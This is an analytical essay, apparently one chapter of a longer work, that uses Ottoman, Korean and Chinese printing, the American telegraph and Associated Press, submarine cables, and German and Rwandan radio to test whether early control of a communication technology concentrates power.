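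*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) reports a Turkish historian's point that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. Bayezid could therefore have issued an order that left no trace there. But the claim that he did is weak evidence, because it first appears a hundred years later, in the work of an unreliable author.

A narrower restriction, on Arabic type, is more plausible. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, cites the French naturalist Pierre Belon, who was in Istanbul in 1546–49 and wrote that Jewish printers there were not allowed to use Arabic type. Jacob Roman, a Jewish book collector, hoped to revive Jewish printing in the city, so he had practical reasons to get the rules right. In 1634 he planned to set an Arabic text in Hebrew letters because, he wrote, the Turks did not want printing in Arabic type.

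In *Printing banned by Islam?*, Pearse (2009) goes further and concludes from much of the same evidence that there was a ban "in practical effect". That may fairly describe what Jewish printers faced. But neither Belon nor Roman mentions a Muslim who asked to print and was refused, so their reports cannot explain why Muslims did not start their own presses.

### Other communities' presses

Printing itself was well known in Istanbul. Members of religious minorities ran presses there for more than two centuries before any Muslim did.

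| Began | Press | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Jewish, Istanbul | Two brothers, refugees from Spain, opened the empire's first press, and others followed in Salonica, Cairo and elsewhere |
| 1567 | Armenian, Istanbul | Abgar of Tokat, who had learned to print in Venice, produced six books in two years |
| 1627 | Greek, Istanbul | The monk Nicodemus Metaxas printed three books before soldiers destroyed the press in January 1628 |
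| 1706 | Arab Christian, Aleppo | Athanasios Dabbās, a bishop, printed Christian books in Arabic type until 1711 |
| 1727 | Muslim, Istanbul | İbrahim Müteferrika received permission to print in Turkish |

Sabev has found no sign that these minorities needed a permit to print for their own communities. When the government acted against a press, rival Christians had usually complained first. Jesuits with French support persuaded the court that Metaxas's press was hostile to Islam. In 1701 officials closed an Armenian press for spreading Catholic doctrine among Armenians of another church, but they left other Armenian printers alone because printing was an old Armenian custom.

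The Aleppo press shows that by 1706 a Christian could use Arabic type in the empire, at least in a provincial city. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes even earlier printing in Arabic script, on poll-tax receipts from the 1690s that were made with woodblocks rather than type, perhaps for the government and perhaps by forgers.

These presses are also a test of the early-control argument. Jews, Armenians and Greeks had printing long before their Muslim rulers did, but this did not give them soldiers, government posts or any political power over those rulers. Their presses mostly produced religious works for small communities.

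### Müteferrika's press

İbrahim Müteferrika was a Hungarian convert to Islam who had become an official at the sultan's court. His partner, Mehmed Said Efendi, had travelled to France with an Ottoman embassy. Müteferrika began with maps, carving a woodblock map of the Sea of Marmara in 1719–20. In 1726 he wrote a treatise on the benefits of printing, arguing that wars had destroyed many Muslim books, that copyists had grown careless and that a press could turn one volume into thousands of accurate copies.

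Müteferrika asked to print dictionaries and works on history, medicine, astronomy, geography and logic, but not religious law, theology, commentaries on the Qur'an or the traditions of the Prophet. The empire's chief religious jurist, the *şeyhülislam*, approved on condition that educated people check the proofs, and the sultan's decree named three judges and the head of an Istanbul lodge of Muslim mystics to oversee this. Because Müteferrika had excluded religious books himself, historians cannot be sure whether he expected a refusal or did not want to print them.

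Müteferrika's press published its first book, an Arabic–Turkish dictionary, in 1729. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, counts sixteen books, the last published in 1742, while Coşgel and colleagues count seventeen. Sabev gives print runs for eleven titles from 1729 to 1734, totaling 6,700 copies. By comparison, Luther's publications had sold more than 300,000 copies in about three years. Müteferrika's cheapest books cost one piaster, but a bound copy of his geography with maps cost fifty.

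After Müteferrika died in 1747, several people briefly revived the press. Most were senior religious scholars, according to *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023). They produced only about sixteen more books by the end of the century. In 1797 the government opened an Imperial Press, mainly because its new military engineering school needed textbooks, and in 1802 it allowed printing on Islamic subjects. Six presses founded in the decade after 1831 published 278 books, and thirteen more presses opened in the following decade.

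Muslims with the sultan's permission printed only about 33 books in the seventy years after 1727. Even if Bayezid did forbid printing, his order cannot explain such low output.

### A sultan's reasons to restrict printing

Coşgel and colleagues, including Jared Rubin, who also studied printing and the Reformation, offer the most developed explanation based on state control. Rulers can collect taxes more easily when people believe they have a right to them. In the Ottoman Empire, religious scholars encouraged that belief through sermons and legal opinions. Their standing depended on teaching in person, since a student normally had to read a text aloud to a teacher and show that he understood it. Printed books would have let people learn without these teachers. Printing could therefore have made the empire richer while reducing the share of its wealth that the sultan could collect.

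In the mathematical version, θ measures how productively society uses a new technology, from 1 (no use) to θ* (the most productive use). The surplus available for taxation is *S*₀θ. The ruler collects a share β₀*e*^(γθ) of it, where γ is negative if the technology weakens the people who support him. His revenue is therefore

*R*(θ) = β₀*S*₀θ*e*^(γθ),

and its rate of change is β₀*S*₀*e*^(γθ)(1 + γθ). Revenue rises with θ as long as γθ is greater than −1. This gives three possible policies:

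- If γ is greater than −1/θ*, revenue keeps rising up to full use, so the ruler allows the technology freely.
- If γ is between −1 and −1/θ*, revenue peaks at θ = −1/γ, so he allows some uses and forbids others.
- If γ is less than −1, revenue falls from the start, so he bans the technology.

If full use of the press would double the surplus (θ* = 2) and γ is −0.8, revenue peaks at θ = 1.25, where it is about 2% higher than with no press. With full use, revenue would be about 10% lower than with no press, although the country would have twice as much to tax. A selfish ruler would therefore give up most of the possible growth. Enforcement costs also affect the ruler's choice, and Coşgel and colleagues point out that forbidding a whole script is cheaper than reading every title.

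They use the same reasoning to explain why Europe was different. By 1450, they argue, European kings and cities depended less on the Church for their authority, universities had ended its monopoly on learning, and a printer in trouble could move to another state. The sultans' attitude changed once local notables, who collected taxes in the provinces, became another source of support. Meanwhile, religious scholars lost respect as a few families took over the highest posts. Half of the 58 chief jurists appointed between 1708 and 1839 came from eleven families.

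The model can explain why the same sultans welcomed guns. Their infantry began using firearms within a few decades of the 1380s, which is hard to reconcile with a general hostility to foreign inventions. Guns strengthened the soldiers who helped to collect taxes, so γ would be positive in the model. But a simpler explanation is that a sultan could order guns for his own army, whereas a printer needed hundreds of private customers.

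Nobody has measured γ. Coşgel and colleagues infer it from what the sultans did. Free adoption, partial restriction and a total ban would each fit some value of γ, so the Ottoman case cannot confirm the model by itself.

They also have to show that there was a restriction. They accept that the order of 1485 is doubtful, but they read the decree of 1727, which says printing is to be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden", as the end of a severe restriction. Those words would suit the launch of an unfamiliar business just as well. Schwartz concluded that Müteferrika included the decree in his first book to promote his press. Asking for permission also doesn't prove that an activity was illegal before. Venetian inventors and craftsmen had petitioned for privileges for products as varied as soap and lasagne.

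The decree of 1588 is harder to reconcile with the model. In it, the sultan ordered officials to protect merchants who sold printed books in Arabic script, though the model implies that such books threatened the scholars he relied on. He may have thought a few imported volumes harmless, particularly if they were works like Euclid's geometry. The Medici family's press in Rome published Euclid in Arabic in 1594, with a copy of the decree at the back.

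The scholars did not act as if the press were a serious threat. Sixteen senior religious officials praised Müteferrika's treatise, and others later ran the press. Their loss of importance to the sultan might explain why he stopped protecting them, but it does not explain why they helped. However, they were approving only non-religious books, which posed little threat to them. The exclusion of religious subjects until 1802 is the best evidence for the model, because religious books might have replaced teachers.

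### Too few buyers

Weak demand explains more of the slow start after 1727. Antoine Galland, a French scholar who lived in Istanbul in the 1670s, saw a bookseller there with a copy of the Medici press's 1593 edition of Avicenna's *Canon of Medicine*, one of the most famous medical books in the Islamic world. The bookseller could not sell it, although he was asking much less for it than for a manuscript of the same work, and his manuscripts did sell. An eighteenth-century inventory in Florence still listed 810 unsold copies of the printed *Canon*, along with 3,096 copies of two other Arabic books, one of them an edition of Euclid.

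Readers had some reason to distrust foreign editions. European printers often knew little Arabic, and a Qur'an printed in Venice in 1537–38 was full of mistakes. But Galland thought the Avicenna more beautiful than any Arabic book printed since, so bad workmanship is not a complete explanation. Istanbul also had a large trade in second-hand manuscripts, many endowed libraries, and students who copied texts for themselves. Sabev cites recent work by the historian Nir Shafir suggesting that manuscripts met most of the demand from scholars and students.

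One explanation is that few people in the Ottoman Empire could read. Historians put literacy there at only 2–3% in about 1800, compared with 10–30% in western Europe in the sixteenth century. Coşgel and colleagues reply that low literacy resulted partly from a shortage of printed books, and that demand would have grown with supply, as it did in Europe. They also point out that Müteferrika had a monopoly and could not print religious works, which would have had the largest market.

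Lifting the exclusion of religious books earlier would have helped Ottoman printing, but it probably would not have created a book trade the size of Europe's in the eighteenth century. Gutenberg had relied on income from Latin grammars and Church documents, and Müteferrika had no equally reliable customer. But even when religious books were legal, they made up only 22% of the titles from the presses founded in the 1830s, and 31% in the next decade.

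### Arabic letters and woodblocks

Arabic script makes type expensive. Its letters join, most change shape according to their place in a word, and some combinations also join vertically. A full set of traditional Ottoman type had about 600 different pieces. In the 1860s the journalist İbrahim Şinasi reduced this to about 120, but the result was less elegant. The American Printing History Association's *Neither Good, Fast, Nor Cheap* describes early Arabic printing as slow and rarely cost-effective, partly because workers often came from a scribal background and had to learn on the job.

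Arabic type raised the cost of preparing an edition (*F* in the earlier formula), so a printer had to sell more copies to compete with a scribe. This was a serious handicap in a small market, but printing in Arabic type was still possible, and printers in Italy had done it by 1514.

A lack of skilled printers is a related explanation. Müteferrika claimed that Ottoman statesmen had often considered starting a press but could not find anyone able to run one. In *Overlooked*, Nemeth (2022) argues that historians have neglected the role of craft in the spread of Arabic type. Yet Istanbul had Jewish and Armenian printers, and Müteferrika hired some of them. Any shortage was probably of people who could design and cut Arabic letters, which these printers had little chance to practise if the authorities kept them from using the script.

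Woodblocks would have avoided the difficulty of the script, because a carver can copy any handwriting. People in Egypt had printed amulets with verses from the Qur'an this way between the tenth and thirteenth centuries, and Müteferrika used blocks for the titles of his books and for the opening invocation of God. But nobody seems to have started a trade in woodblock books, which suggests that the script was not the main obstacle to printing. It did influence which method people chose once they wanted to print. In the nineteenth century many Muslim printers turned to lithography, which reproduces writing from a flat stone, and the first officially approved printed Ottoman Qur'an, in 1874, was lithographed.

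### The copyists

Marsigli reported that the Turks did not print because they did not want to put 90,000 copyists in Istanbul out of work. The figure is hard to believe for a city of perhaps 600,000 or 700,000 people, but the explanation was common. Baron Joseph von Petrasch wrote in 1747 that Ottomans had discussed a press under Mehmed IV (r. 1648–1687), but that scribes and scholars had prevented it because printed books would be so much cheaper. He added that no law forbade printing.

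Petrasch wrote at least sixty years later, and Sabev knows of no Ottoman document that confirms his account. Seventeenth-century Ottoman authors who mentioned printing called it "strange" but efficient, and did not condemn it. One of them, the geographer Kātib Çelebi, complained that without printing even a single map was difficult to reproduce.

Başaran shows that religious scholars and calligraphers worked for the presses as editors, proofreaders and designers of letters. Her evidence comes mostly from the nineteenth century, when the government was paying for printing and such jobs existed. A scribe in 1670 had no such job available and might well have felt differently about printing. Some scribes probably objected, but there is little sign that they were organised or powerful enough to delay printing for two centuries unless the government helped them or readers were indifferent.

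### Korea's royal foundries

A Korean official recorded that printers used cast metal type to produce 28 copies of a guide to court ritual in about the 1230s, but no copy remains. The oldest surviving book printed with metal type is the *Jikji*, a collection of Buddhist teachings that monks at a temple in Cheongju printed in 1377.

In 1403 King Taejong of Korea founded a royal type foundry. He said that rulers needed to read widely, but Chinese books were hard to obtain, and woodblocks wore out and could never cover every book worth having. Workers cast several hundred thousand pieces of type by carving each character in wood, pressing it into fine sand and pouring bronze into the hollow. Unlike Gutenberg, they had no press, so they laid paper on the inked type and rubbed it by hand. The earliest royal type sat in wax and kept shifting, which limited printers to a few sheets a day. By 1434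 the type fitted together tightly enough for them to print more than forty.

The Korean court printed Confucian classics, histories, laws and books on medicine and farming. Editions were often a few hundred copies at most, which the king gave to officials, schools and libraries. If a book was needed more widely, provincial officials had it carved on woodblocks. Metal type was useful to the court for printing many different books in small numbers with the same pieces, rather than for printing any one book cheaply.

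Private printing was generally legal in Korea, and temples, academies and wealthy families printed their own books, mostly from woodblocks. But businesses that printed government information risked punishment. In 1577 some people in Seoul began printing the court gazette with movable type and selling it. Government offices had approved this, but King Seonjo shut it down within months and punished about thirty people, partly because he feared that foreigners would learn state secrets.

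Cost and demand probably mattered more than such prohibitions. Bronze was scarce, and a printer of Chinese characters needed an enormous stock of type. The educated class was small, and many of its members received books as royal gifts or copied them. Officials proposed a public bookshop several times in the early sixteenth century, but the proposals failed. Coins did not circulate widely until the late seventeenth century, which made it harder to run any business that depended on many small sales.

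Koreans also had a script that ordinary people could learn quickly. King Sejong published a Korean alphabet of 28 letters in 1446, but most scholars and officials went on writing in Chinese. Printers benefited less from the small number of letters than they could have, because Koreans group the letters into square syllables, and type founders usually cast each syllable as a separate piece. Commercial publishers eventually sold many cheap novels in the alphabet, mainly in the nineteenth century, but they printed them from woodblocks.

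### Commercial woodblocks in China

Movable type appeared even earlier in China, where a commoner called Bi Sheng made it from baked clay in the 1040s. But woodblocks remained the normal method there until the nineteenth century, and they supported a far larger book trade than Korea's bronze type did.

Woodblock printing needed little capital because a publisher had to pay for carving, paper, ink and labour, but not for a press or a foundry. He could print fifty copies, store the blocks and print more when those sold. A European printer had to guess how many copies he could sell, because he needed the type for the next job. Matteo Ricci, an Italian missionary who lived in China from 1583 to 1610, thought that a Chinese carver could finish a block about as fast as a European could set and correct a page of type. He was also struck by how many books there were and how little they cost.

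Publishers at Jianyang in southeast China had been selling books on a large scale since before 1200, and the trade grew rapidly from about 1550. They sold novels, almanacs, medical handbooks, encyclopaedias and guides to the civil service examinations. Most men could take the examinations, and passing could lead to a government post, so many families had a reason to buy books. The historian Evelyn Rawski estimated that by the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries 30–45% of Chinese men could read at least a little.

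Chinese emperors censored books and reserved the official calendar for the state. In the 1770s and 1780s, the Qianlong emperor had officials find and destroy more than two thousand works. But most publishers did not need approval before printing a book, and no guild had a monopoly like that of London's Stationers.

Widespread printing did not bring China anything like the Reformation. Historians generally blame the fall of the Ming dynasty in 1644 on famine, empty treasuries and military defeat, and the Manchu rulers who replaced it kept the civil service examinations and the Confucian classics. The historian Kai-wing Chow has argued that commercial publishing still weakened the government's authority to interpret those classics, because examination candidates bought guides in which independent critics disagreed with the official reading. If so, editors and writers gained some of the government's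 influence, but printing did not change who governed.

Several differences from Europe may explain this. China had no single church whose doctrine a pamphleteer could attack, and a dissident who fled one province was usually still under the same emperor. Printing had also spread over centuries, so no generation saw a sudden increase in books.

### Separating control, demand and script

China and Korea used the same characters, and printers in both countries knew how to use blocks and type, so script cannot explain why China had a large commercial book trade and Korea did not. It does help explain why commercial publishers in both countries preferred woodblocks. Japanese invaders took Korean type home in the 1590s, and printers in Japan used movable type for about fifty years. They returned to blocks as the market grew.

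State control is harder to separate from demand. Korea's kings controlled the best metal type, but anyone with a carver and some wood could print without it, so low demand is the more likely reason that commercial printing stayed small there, although the punishments of 1577 must have discouraged some people. Like China, Korea had civil service examinations, but it had perhaps a tenth of China's population, and in practice a narrower elite competed for office. In the Ottoman Empire, the closest equivalent to China's examination candidates were students of religion and law, and nobody could legally print the books they studied until 1802. The ban therefore also reduced the demand that printers could serve, because these students were the buyers they could most easily have found.

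Korea is a clear example of step 1 of the early-control argument but a poor example of step 2. The court controlled a scarce technology for generations and used it to choose what officials read, but this gave Korea no evident advantage over its neighbours. China is a difficulty for step 4 because the emperors kept their power even though woodblock printing was common and open to almost anyone with a little money. Their power had never depended on being the only people with books, and they still decided which learning led to a government post.

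## Did the telegraph and radio spread influence or concentrate it?

A Chinese publisher with a carver and some wood could put a book before the public, so China had many publishers as well as many readers. In the United States, by contrast, about eight in ten households owned a radio by 1940, but only a few hundred stations had licences to broadcast, and a handful of companies supplied much of their programming. A technology can be widely used, even to send private messages, while a few people or companies decide what large audiences read or hear.

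Step 4 of the early-control argument, that wide use removes the first holder's advantage, is true only if many people use the technology to send messages, not just to receive them. A million new radio listeners give a broadcaster a bigger audience but don't help a rival who has no transmitter.

### Why telegraph companies merged

The American telegraph began with open competition. Samuel Morse failed to sell his patent to the government, and his agent sold it piecemeal to regional investors, according to Nonnenmacher's *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry*. Rival patents followed, and by 1851 the census counted 75 companies with 21,147 miles of wire. When new firms entered a route, rates fell by more than half. But by 1866, Western Union had absorbed its last two large competitors and held over 90% of the market.

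Part of the reason was quality of service. A message from Boston to St Louis might cross the lines of five firms, and if it arrived garbled or not at all, none of them accepted the blame. A single owner took more care. Putting all the wires between two cities on one route also saved money.

The arithmetic of networks also favored large companies. A network with *n* offices can connect *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of places. Two separate networks of 50 offices connect 1,225 pairs each, or 2,450 in total, but if they merge they connect 4,950. A newcomer with 10 offices has a tenth as many offices as the merged company but connects only 45 pairs, less than 1% as many. Challengers built on the busy routes first because some pairs are worth far more than others. Even so, Western Union's most durable rival, the Postal Telegraph Company, never had more than about a fifth of the market.

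Customers did fairly well under the monopoly. Western Union's average charge fell from $1.09 in 1867 to 30 cents in 1900, a much steeper fall than in prices generally, while its traffic rose from 5.8 million messages a year to 63.2 million. But 30 to 40 cents of every dollar it took in was profit. Even in 1900 it carried less than one message per American, and most telegrams were about business.

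The telegraph concentrated some influence in the hands of people who didn't own telegraph lines. In 1846 grain prices in Buffalo lagged four days behind those in New York. Two years later, the telegraph connected the cities and both markets set prices at the same time, but New York increasingly set them for everybody. By 1910 the New York Stock Exchange handled 90% of the country's bond trades and two-thirds of its share trades.

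### One company for wires, one for news

New York newspapers formed the Associated Press (AP) in the 1840s to share the cost of telegraphed news. After 1866 the AP and Western Union needed each other. The AP gave the company an enormous amount of business and the goodwill of its member newspapers, and in return it got low rates and good service. A newspaper outside the AP had to pay far more for news from distant cities, and existing members could often keep a local competitor from joining.

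In *News over the Wires*, Blondheim describes the Associated Press (AP) as the first national monopoly in America's private sector and Western Union as the first industrial one. Blevins, in notes on the book, dates the alliance between the two to 1867–1881 and adds that the news monopoly was never quite complete or stable. The AP had to keep renegotiating with Western Union, and its New York and western branches quarrelled.

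Reformers wanted Congress to move the telegraph to the Post Office, as Britain was doing. They failed, and some then helped build the telephone system, according to Revolutions in Communication (2023). Nonnenmacher reports that bills to regulate or compete with Western Union came up in almost every session of Congress and that the company's lobbyists blocked nearly all of them. This is some of the better evidence for step 3, because the company used its profits and connections to protect its position.

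It is harder to show that the monopoly changed how Americans voted. The best study of the telegraph and elections, Wang's *The Electric Telegraph, News Coverage and Political Participation* (2023), covers an earlier period, 1844 to 1852. Wang mapped when each line opened and measured how far each county was from the nearest daily newspaper with a wire to Washington. As that distance shrank by about 260 miles, turnout in presidential elections rose by 3.2 percentage points. Small weekly papers, which could not afford telegrams, copied the news from the dailies and covered national politics more. Neither party gained a noticeable share of the vote. Many companies owned the wires in those years, so the result reflects the effect of fast news under competition. There is no equally good test for the years when one company and one news agency dominated.

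### The election of 1876

People usually cite the presidential election of 1876 to show what the two companies could do with their position. The Democrat, Samuel Tilden, won the popular vote, but both parties claimed Florida, Louisiana and South Carolina. After four months a commission gave every disputed electoral vote to the Republican, Rutherford Hayes, who won by 185 to 184.

The law professor Tim Wu used the election as the first lesson in a history of information monopolies. In a passage that Dialogic (2013) reproduces, Wu writes that Western Union and the AP wanted Hayes in office, partly because he was a close friend of William Henry Smith, an important figure at the AP. Both the friendship and the AP's slant are well documented. Tilden's supporters called the AP the "Hayessociated Press" (Lasar, 2011).

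History News Network repeats a more dramatic story about election night, that Western Union leaked a telegram to the *New York Times* to stop Hayes from conceding. Hoogenboom, in *Disputed Election*, explains the events without a leak. Daniel Sickles, a Republican general, telegraphed the doubtful states on his own initiative and received encouraging replies. The *Times*'s fiercely Republican managing editor, John Reid, also had AP dispatches giving Florida and Oregon to Hayes, and a hint that the Democrats were unsure of their count. In the usual version, that hint was an enquiry from Democratic officials to the newspaper.

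Lasar makes the most serious allegation, that Western Union secretly passed leading Democrats' telegrams to Smith during the dispute and that he relayed what he learned to the Hayes camp. (Lasar calls him Henry Nash Smith, the name of a twentieth-century literary scholar.) The company had the means, since it kept a copy of every message, though it insisted that all of them were strictly confidential. Its disclosure of telegrams to Congress is better documented. On 20 January 1877 the Columbus Daily Enquirer reported that Western Union's managers had given in to a House committee and would hand over political dispatches.

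Some of those telegrams later reached the press and embarrassed the Democrats. They showed attempts to buy the state boards that certified the vote, as American Heritage recounts. Tilden's nephew had negotiated in code, and a congressional investigation used his messages as evidence in 1878, according to HarpWeek.

It is therefore a fact that the news was slanted and that the company could read its customers' messages. The secret channel to Hayes is an allegation consistent with those facts. None of this shows that the telegraph decided the election. State boards, federal troops and a commission that split eight to seven along party lines had much more direct control over the result.

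### Submarine cables

British companies had the advantage in undersea telegraph cables. They had the capital, most of the cable-laying ships and the best access to gutta-percha, a tree gum from Southeast Asia that kept seawater out of the wire. They owned about two-thirds of the world's submarine cable in the early 1890s and more than half in 1908. In peacetime anyone could pay to use these cables, and foreign governments sent their own messages over them.

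France and Germany began to lay more of their own cables around 1900 because they worried about this dependence. On 5 August 1914, within hours of Britain's declaration of war, a British ship cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. The Germans retaliated by raiding British cable stations in the Pacific and Indian Oceans, but the British had so many other routes that they soon restored service. German diplomats had to rely on radio, which anybody could intercept, and on the cables of neutral countries.

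One of those neutral routes ran through London. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used the American diplomatic cable to propose an alliance with Mexico against the United States. British codebreakers read the telegram and passed it to Washington, and Congress declared war in April. German submarine attacks on American ships probably mattered at least as much to that decision. Still, the episode shows step 2 more clearly than anything in the history of printing, because a country that had built a network early could silence an enemy and read its messages.

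Wider ownership of cables did little to end this advantage. A rival technology weakened the monopoly, as with parchment in Innis's account. In the late 1920s, cheap long-distance shortwave radio undercut the cable companies so badly that the British government arranged a merger to save them.

### How radio amateurs lost the air

Two nearby radio transmitters on the same frequency make each other unintelligible, whereas two printers in the same street can work at the same time. Interference limits the number of senders but not the number of listeners, so some rule has to determine who may transmit, where, and with how much power.

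In the United States, the first large group of radio users were amateurs, many of them teenage boys with home-made sets who talked to each other in Morse code. The navy complained that they drowned out official messages and sometimes sent false ones. After the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, amid confused radio reports, Congress required every transmitter to have a licence and confined amateurs to short wavelengths that engineers thought nearly useless.

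Radio broadcasting grew quickly after 1920. Within about two years the United States had more than 500 stations, and universities, churches, newspapers and department stores ran many of them. In 1926 a court ruled that the Commerce Department had no authority to assign frequencies, and stations began to change channels and raise their transmitting power as they liked. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which set up a commission to choose among applicants.

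The commissioners cleared 40 channels for powerful stations that could be heard over long distances. They preferred broadcasters with good equipment and programmes for a general audience, which in practice meant commercial ones. Many university stations had to share a frequency or accept poor hours, and more than half of them closed within a few years. Two national networks, NBC and CBS, rented telephone lines to send the same programmes to stations across the country, so one expensive show could reach millions.

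The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1959 that the scarcity of frequencies did not require officials to choose who could broadcast. Land is scarce too, and governments let people buy and sell it. But an auction of frequencies would probably also have favoured rich broadcasters. The commissioners could also have reserved channels for colleges or lower-powered local stations, but mostly chose not to. Although physics required some limit on the number of broadcasters, political decisions explain much of who they were.

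In Britain, amateurs had little chance to broadcast. The Post Office wanted to avoid the confusion of American radio, and from 1922 it licensed only one broadcaster, the BBC.

### German radio before and after January 1933

German broadcasting is a particularly good test because control of the stations changed while the transmitters and most of the audience stayed the same. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used this change to study radio's effects first under opponents of the Nazis and then under the Nazis.

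People who bought radios were richer and more urban than others, so simply comparing listeners with everyone else would be misleading. The researchers instead calculated the signal strength in each place from the transmitters' position and power and the terrain in between. They then compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with good and bad reception that were otherwise similar.

| Period | What stations broadcast | Where reception was better |
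|---|---|---|
| Before 1929 | Very little politics | No clear difference in the Nazi vote |
| 1929–32 | News that favoured the Weimar government | The Nazi vote grew more slowly |
| February–March 1933 | Nazi campaign broadcasts | The earlier effect went into reverse |
| After March 1933 | Nazi propaganda | More people joined the party |

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the last election in which other parties could compete took place on 5 March. In those five weeks, Nazi control of radio reversed the effect of years of earlier pro-government news.

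The reversal makes several other explanations unlikely. If places with good reception had been more liberal to begin with, they should have resisted the Nazis in March 1933 as well. If radio had favoured extremists because it suited shouted speeches, it should have helped them before 1933. The 1933 campaign was not a normal one, because the Nazis beat and arrested opponents and suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire in February. But this would distort the comparison only if the violence was worse, or more effective, where the signal was strong. That is possible but unlikely, because signal strength depended partly on the hills between a town and a transmitter, which probably had little effect on the violence.

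Radio's influence also had limits. The Nazi share of the national vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932 while radio stations opposed the party. Pro-government news slowed the rise but didn't come close to stopping it. Only about a quarter of households had a radio by early 1933. Later, anti-Semitic broadcasts led to more attacks on Jews and more denunciations of them by ordinary citizens, but mainly in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, and the broadcasts backfired where that history was weak.

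The Nazis had done nothing to develop radio and gained control of it ten years after German broadcasting began, when they took over the government. Earlier governments had kept tight control of the stations, partly to keep extremists off the air, and the Nazis inherited those controls. This is a problem for the argument that a powerful technology should be entrusted to a responsible authority. But scattered private ownership might not have kept the Nazis out either, since they soon closed or took over newspapers that had hundreds of different owners.

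### Rwanda's hate radio

In Rwanda in 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority led a campaign to exterminate the Tutsi minority and killed at least 500,000 people in about a hundred days. Few Rwandans in the countryside could read newspapers, and radio was most people's only source of news. The most popular station, RTLM, belonged to Hutu extremists with close ties to the government. Its broadcasters called Tutsis cockroaches, urged listeners to kill them and made clear that nobody would be punished for it.

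In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much the radio station RTLM affected participation in the Rwandan genocide. Rwanda is very hilly, so one village might receive RTLM while a similar one behind a ridge did not. He compared the share of each village with reception to the number of residents prosecutors later charged with taking part. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage was associated with 12–13% more participants. Reception of another station, which did not call for killing, made no difference, so RTLM's content seems to have mattered more than having a radio signal.

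He attributed about 51,000 of 509,000 participants, or 10%, to RTLM. The share was much higher for organised militias, at about 22,000 of 77,000. Some 16,000 of these 22,000 came from spillovers, in which a militia grew because neighbouring villages had reception. This suggests that the broadcasts won over a limited number of local organisers, who then recruited others face to face.

Several researchers think this gives radio too much weight. Scott Straus's *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007) had already argued from interviews with perpetrators that RTLM was not a primary cause of the genocide. On that evidence, the station set off some attacks, especially around the capital, and helped members of the elite coordinate.

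In *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, published by the American free-speech group FIRE, Gordon Danning objects to using radio reception as a measure of listening. Rwandans often listened together in places with a good signal, and many worked high on the slopes, where reception was better than in the valleys. One militia member listened on the roof of his shop and climbed down to tell everybody what he had heard. Danning also found that a statistical model predicted local violence almost as well without the radio data.

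Neither point is decisive. Random errors in measuring who listened would normally make the estimated effect too small, although errors that varied with altitude could bias it either way. A factor that caused 10% of participation might add very little to a model's predictions, particularly when so many other things affected the violence.

More recent data cast more doubt on the 10% estimate. In *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*, Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) used what they consider more accurate measures of coverage and participation and found no significant link between the two. They did find that violence was more likely to start immediately in areas with coverage. The evidence now better supports the claim that RTLM helped organisers begin the killing than the claim that it drew in tens of thousands of extra killers. An earlier start could still have caused many deaths,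 since the killing ended only when a Tutsi-led rebel army won the war.

### Wu's cycle

In *The Master Switch* (2010), Wu argued that the telephone, radio, film and television followed a similar course. Hobbyists and small firms experiment with an open technology. An entrepreneur then turns it into a reliable product, absorbs or excludes the others and closes the system, often with government help. It stays closed until a new invention or an antitrust case breaks it open, and the process starts again. Wu called this "the Cycle" and wanted the law to keep companies that own the channels separate from those that supply the content.

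American radio and the telegraph up to 1866 fit this pattern well. Early printing mostly did the opposite, spreading from one workshop in Mainz to competing firms in more than a hundred cities, although London's printing trade became closed under the Stationers' Company.

The American telephone is probably the best counterexample among Wu's own industries. It began closed because Bell's patents gave one company a legal monopoly. When the main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies and farmers' cooperatives opened exchanges, and by 1907 they had about half the country's telephones. Bell's company, AT&T, then bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. In 1913, under pressure from the Justice Department, it agreed to connect independents and to give up Western Union, which it had controlled since 1909. British broadcasting also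 began closed, as a BBC monopoly, and opened to commercial television in 1955.

Wu discusses the independents and does not claim that a closed system lasts forever. But if every opening counts as the start of a new cycle, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. The theory also doesn't predict how long each phase will last, which matters most to people living through one. The cases are mostly American networks of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and they have much in common besides being information technologies.

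### What makes control concentrate

| | Network effects | Limited channels | Fixed costs | One-way | Who controlled sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing, 1500s | Weak | No | Moderate | Yes | Many firms, but often one per city |
| US telegraph, 1870s | Strong | No | High | No | Western Union, with the AP for news |
| Submarine cables, 1900 | Strong | No | Very high | No | Mostly British companies |
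| US radio, 1930s | Moderate | Yes | High | Yes | Licensed stations and a few networks |

Network effects and high fixed costs both favour large firms. Fixed costs, which also help to concentrate the compute for AI, keep out anyone without capital, but a rich newcomer can overcome them. Unless the law makes the large network connect to the small ones, as AT&T agreed to do, network effects are harder to overcome because customers want to join the network that other customers use. When radio channels are limited, whoever grants the licences decides who can broadcast.

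One-way transmission lets the owner of a medium decide what its audience receives. Western Union could overcharge its customers and perhaps read their messages, but the customers wrote them. Whoever ran a German radio station in 1933 decided what its listeners heard and did not have to let anyone reply. One-way transmission does not concentrate ownership by itself, since books are also one-way and thousands of firms printed them.

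There are so few cases, and several of these features occur together so often, that nobody can say how much each one contributes. Being early seems to have mattered less than any of them. Morse and the amateurs had these technologies first, but most of the power went to latecomers who bought up the network, won the licences or took over the government that controlled the stations.

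## What happened when governments restricted typewriters, photocopiers and encryption?

A person with a typewriter could write for the public without a broadcast frequency or access to anyone's network, so communist governments in Eastern Europe tried to control the machines. Romania's restriction lasted until the regime fell. In the 1990s the US government tried to control encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. It failed almost at once to stop people who sought out strong encryption, but for most of a decade its restriction weakened the software that everybody else used.

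### Romania's typewriter decree

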